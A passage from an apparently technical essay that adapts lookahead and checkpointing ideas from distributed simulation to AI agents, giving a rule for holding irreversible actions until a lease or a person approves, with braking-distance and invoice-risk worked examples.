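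Reducing the overhead of saving states would also weaken one argument for UVT, which is that irreversible work avoids that overhead. *Grid Checkpointing* reports a working system that, compared with an established method, at least halved the processor time needed to track changes in memory. That system runs ahead within a window but isn't a UVT simulator. If saving states takes very little time, the main remaining benefit of a guarantee is that a system can release output and free memory sooner.

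### A rule for agents

An AI agent can use the same division, but it has no GVT for the outside world, so its limit on irreversible work doesn't rise by itself. Without a guarantee, even a recent check says nothing about the next second. This suggests a cautious rule for an agent whose lookahead is unknown:

1. The designer sets the lookahead to zero for everything that no stated mechanism protects, however stable it has been in the past.
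2. The agent may perform free reads that disclose nothing, and writes that it can fully reverse.
3. This work stops at a fixed limit on steps, time, money or storage.
4. The agent holds every other action, including those it could only compensate for. It releases an action only when a lease or commit guard covers the conditions that the action depends on.
5. If a guarantee proves false, the designer sets that lookahead back to zero, and somebody checks every action that relied on it.

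The limit in step 3 plays the role of TVT. If each step costs $0.10 and the owner is willing to lose $5 on discarded work, the agent may take 50 steps before it must stop and confirm something. Without a limit, an agent could work for hours on a plan that its first held action later rules out.

Under this rule, the archiving agent may copy the reports to a private folder even if it doesn't know how soon a colleague might edit one. Even after 200 earlier runs, it must wait to delete the originals until it has a lease on them or has moved them to a folder that nobody else can change.

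The rule can cause a deadlock. Suppose one agent won't delete the originals until a second agent has emailed colleagues the new folder's location, and the second agent won't send that email until the originals are gone. A simulator can break a deadlock by handling the earliest event, but these two actions have no timestamps that show which should come first. A person has to decide, so each held action needs a time limit after which the agent asks a person.

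The rule also helps little if most of an agent's work is irreversible. An agent that answers customers can't take back a reply, so it would have to check before each one. No experiment cited here tests the whole rule on AI agents. The argument for it is that it limits how much work a wrong guess about lookahead can waste, provided the agent can reverse its writes and the guards cover the right conditions.

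### When waiting causes harm

The rule assumes that an agent can hold an action without making things worse. A moving car can't do this, which is why it needs the fail-safe trajectories described earlier.

Suppose a parked van hides part of the pavement, and the car's sensors can see behind the van only from 10 metres away. Until then, someone could step out at any moment, so the car has no lookahead for that spot. It must be able to stop before reaching the van. With the reaction time and dry-road braking from the earlier example (0.5 seconds and 5 m/s²), its speed v when it is 10 metres away has to satisfy

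0.5v + v²/10 ≤ 10,

which gives at most about 7.8 m/s, or 28 km/h. The car therefore has to slow down before it can see whether anyone is there.

Once the sensors can see behind the van, the car may regain some lookahead. If the nearest person is 16 metres from the car's path and can't run faster than 8 m/s, nobody can reach the path in less than two seconds. This guarantee depends on how fast people can physically run, not on how pedestrians behaved on earlier drives.

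Stopping isn't safe everywhere, however. A car that stops on a railway crossing because it can't confirm that the road ahead is clear may be in more danger than if it had kept moving. It should wait in front of the crossing, where it can stop safely, until it has confirmed that there is room on the other side.

Software agents can face the same problem. Suppose an agent is moving an online shop to a new database. If it shuts down the old database and then waits for someone to approve the new one, customers can't order anything. The agent should prepare the new database, test it and get approval while the old one is still running. It also needs a tested way to switch back, because it may lose its connection halfway.

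Sometimes every option carries a risk. Suppose an agent can't confirm a $5,000 invoice before a deadline, and paying late adds a $50 fee. If there is a 2% chance that the invoice is fraudulent and the money unrecoverable, paying on time has an expected loss of $100, so waiting is better. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected loss is $25, so paying on time is better. These figures are only estimates, so the company should decide in advance how large a payment the agent may make based on them.
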